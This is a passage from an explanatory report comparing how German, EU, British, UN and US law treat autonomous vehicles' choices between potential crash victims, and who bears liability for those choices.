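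Section 1e doesn't mention the number of people at risk. That number isn't a personal characteristic of any of them, so the wording of the ban neither prevents manufacturers from taking it into account nor requires them to. A court might still decide that the constitution limits its use, given the judgment on the airliner.

It is also unclear how far the ban on using personal characteristics extends. The same impact is more dangerous for older pedestrians, so a planner that used age to estimate harm would protect them more, without treating anyone's life as more valuable. But this arguably still weighs people by a personal characteristic. Using a child's small size to predict that she may run into the road seems easier to defend, because the prediction doesn't involve judging how much her life counts.

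A 2022 European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles repeats the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. It also forbids prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside. A manufacturer that always put its passengers first, as Mercedes-Benz reportedly planned to, could not get a fully automated car approved under it.

### Britain, the United Nations and the United States

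Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general safety standard and has no rule about choosing between victims. Before a car may drive itself on British roads, the government must authorize it as able to do so safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles for judging this, which must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

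This standard is useful for most crashes. A careful and competent driver slows down outside a school, and investigators can compare a car's speed with that driver's. The standard is less useful in a trolley-style dilemma, because a careful driver with one second to act has no settled way of choosing between two groups, and either choice might meet it. The Act also compares levels of safety, so a car could do very well in general and still handle a rare dilemma in a way that most people would condemn.

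The United Nations has a narrower rule, Regulation No. 157, which has been in force since January 2021. It covers cars that keep themselves in a lane under set conditions and hand control back to a human driver when necessary. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised this to 130 km/h. The car must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another one, but the regulation doesn't specify what the car should do if avoiding one person means hitting someone else. It also limits the system to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are not allowed and a barrier separates the two directions of traffic, which prevents most trolley-style dilemmas.

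A broader UN regulation would cover driverless cars on other roads as well. The UN forum that writes vehicle regulations scheduled the vote on it for June 2026, and if adopted then, it would normally take effect early in 2027. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to show, with documents and tests, that their system is free of unreasonable risk. This approach is closer to the British one than to section 1e.

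The United States has no federal rule about whom a car should hit. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and the regulator can require a recall if a vehicle proves unreasonably dangerous. In guidance issued in 2016, federal officials asked companies to consider how their cars would resolve ethical conflicts, but they left the subject out of the guidance that replaced it a year later. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads and under what conditions. An American company therefore has more freedom than a German one to set these priorities, but less protection if a jury disapproves of its choices.

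### Five people against one, and a child against an adult

Suppose an empty driverless car can't stop in time to avoid hitting five people in its lane, but could swerve and hit one person beside the lane instead. In a second version, an adult is in the lane and a child is beside it, or the other way around.

| Rules | Five people or one | A child or an adult |
|---|---|---|
| German road traffic act | No explicit rule on numbers | The car may not favor either because of age |
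| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Depends on what a careful and competent driver would do, which is unclear | The same, with no explicit ban on using age |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | No duty to swerve, since that would cause another collision | The same |
| United States | No federal rule on the choice | No federal rule on the choice |

None of these rules clearly requires the car to turn toward the one person, though most Moral Machine participants and many of the experts would have wanted it to. But Meder and colleagues' participants preferred the car to stay in its lane when outcomes were uncertain, as they would be on a real road. A manufacturer that programs its cars to brake and stay in lane therefore faces fairly little legal risk in all four systems. It can cite some surveys in support, but it would still have to explain why five people died when the car could have hit one.

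German law bars a car from choosing between a child and an adult by age, which directly contradicts what most people say they want. The ban is reasonable for today's cars, even for someone who thinks children should come first, because the cars can't estimate age reliably. A car that stayed in its lane would kill the child in some cases and the adult in others. Overall, participants liked this impartial option best, but they rejected it most often when the choice was between people of different ages.

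The law leaves manufacturers the most discretion when two people are in the car's lane and it will hit one of them, because neither staying in lane nor braking determines which one. German law forbids choosing between them by age, but the manufacturer still decides whether the car should hold its exact course, minimize total risk or protect whoever is worst off. In ordinary traffic, the manufacturer also decides how much room to leave a cyclist beyond the legal minimum.

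### Who answers for the choice

The German commission observed that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily to blame, given the pressure of the moment. An engineer who writes the same choice into software months earlier does not have that excuse. The commission concluded that responsibility shifts from the driver to the companies that make and operate the system, and to the public bodies that approve it.

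In Germany, an injured person can usually claim first from the vehicle's keeper, who is liable even when not at fault and must be insured. The keeper of a robotaxi is normally the company that runs it. The victim or the insurer can then pursue the manufacturer if the product was defective. A revised EU directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product for this purpose.

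Britain separates compensation from blame in a similar way. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. Under the 2024 Act, a company must answer to the government for how each authorized car drives. A person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but can be for other offences, such as failing to take over after a valid request from the car. If nobody on board has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator also has duties.

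American victims mostly rely on state law, which allows them to sue a manufacturer for a defective design. They often have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. In a trolley-style dilemma, the victim can always argue that one existed, because the car could have hit somebody else. The company would have to defend its rule to a jury considering one death by showing how many people the rule protects over many journeys. The company would probably find it easier to defend a car that braked in its lane than one that turned toward someone who had been safe.

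Liability can also give companies a bad incentive. American courts commonly base part of the damages for a death on the victim's lost earnings, so a company that programmed its cars to minimize expected payments would protect poor people less than rich ones. Section 1e would forbid this in Germany when lives are at stake. A federal ban on weighing people by personal characteristics would forbid it in the United States too, with little burden on companies that don't intend to do it.

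The Tempe crash shows that blame does not always fall on a system's designers. Uber's engineers had programmed the pause before braking, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The charge was reasonable, since she had not been watching the road. Without a safety driver, any criminal case would have had to address the engineers' decision or the managers who approved it.

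To judge that decision, a court needs to know what the car was doing and why. German law requires the keeper to store data about a car's position, speed and acceleration after accidents, near misses and unplanned swerves. These records would help identify cases in which a car avoided one person by endangering another. But the law does not require the keeper to store the planner's rejected trajectories or its risk estimates, so a court could see that the car had swerved toward someone but not what the manufacturer had programmed it to protect.

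Passengers have the weakest connection to the choice. Several of the experts thought that people who ride in a driverless car accept its risks, but accepting a risk to oneself is different from being responsible for what the car does to others. A robotaxi passenger doesn't select the software's priorities and can't change them during the ride. If manufacturers gave owners a setting that protected the people inside at the expense of those outside, an owner who chose it would have made part of the decision in advance. It would then be fair to hold that owner partly responsible, along with the company that offered the setting.
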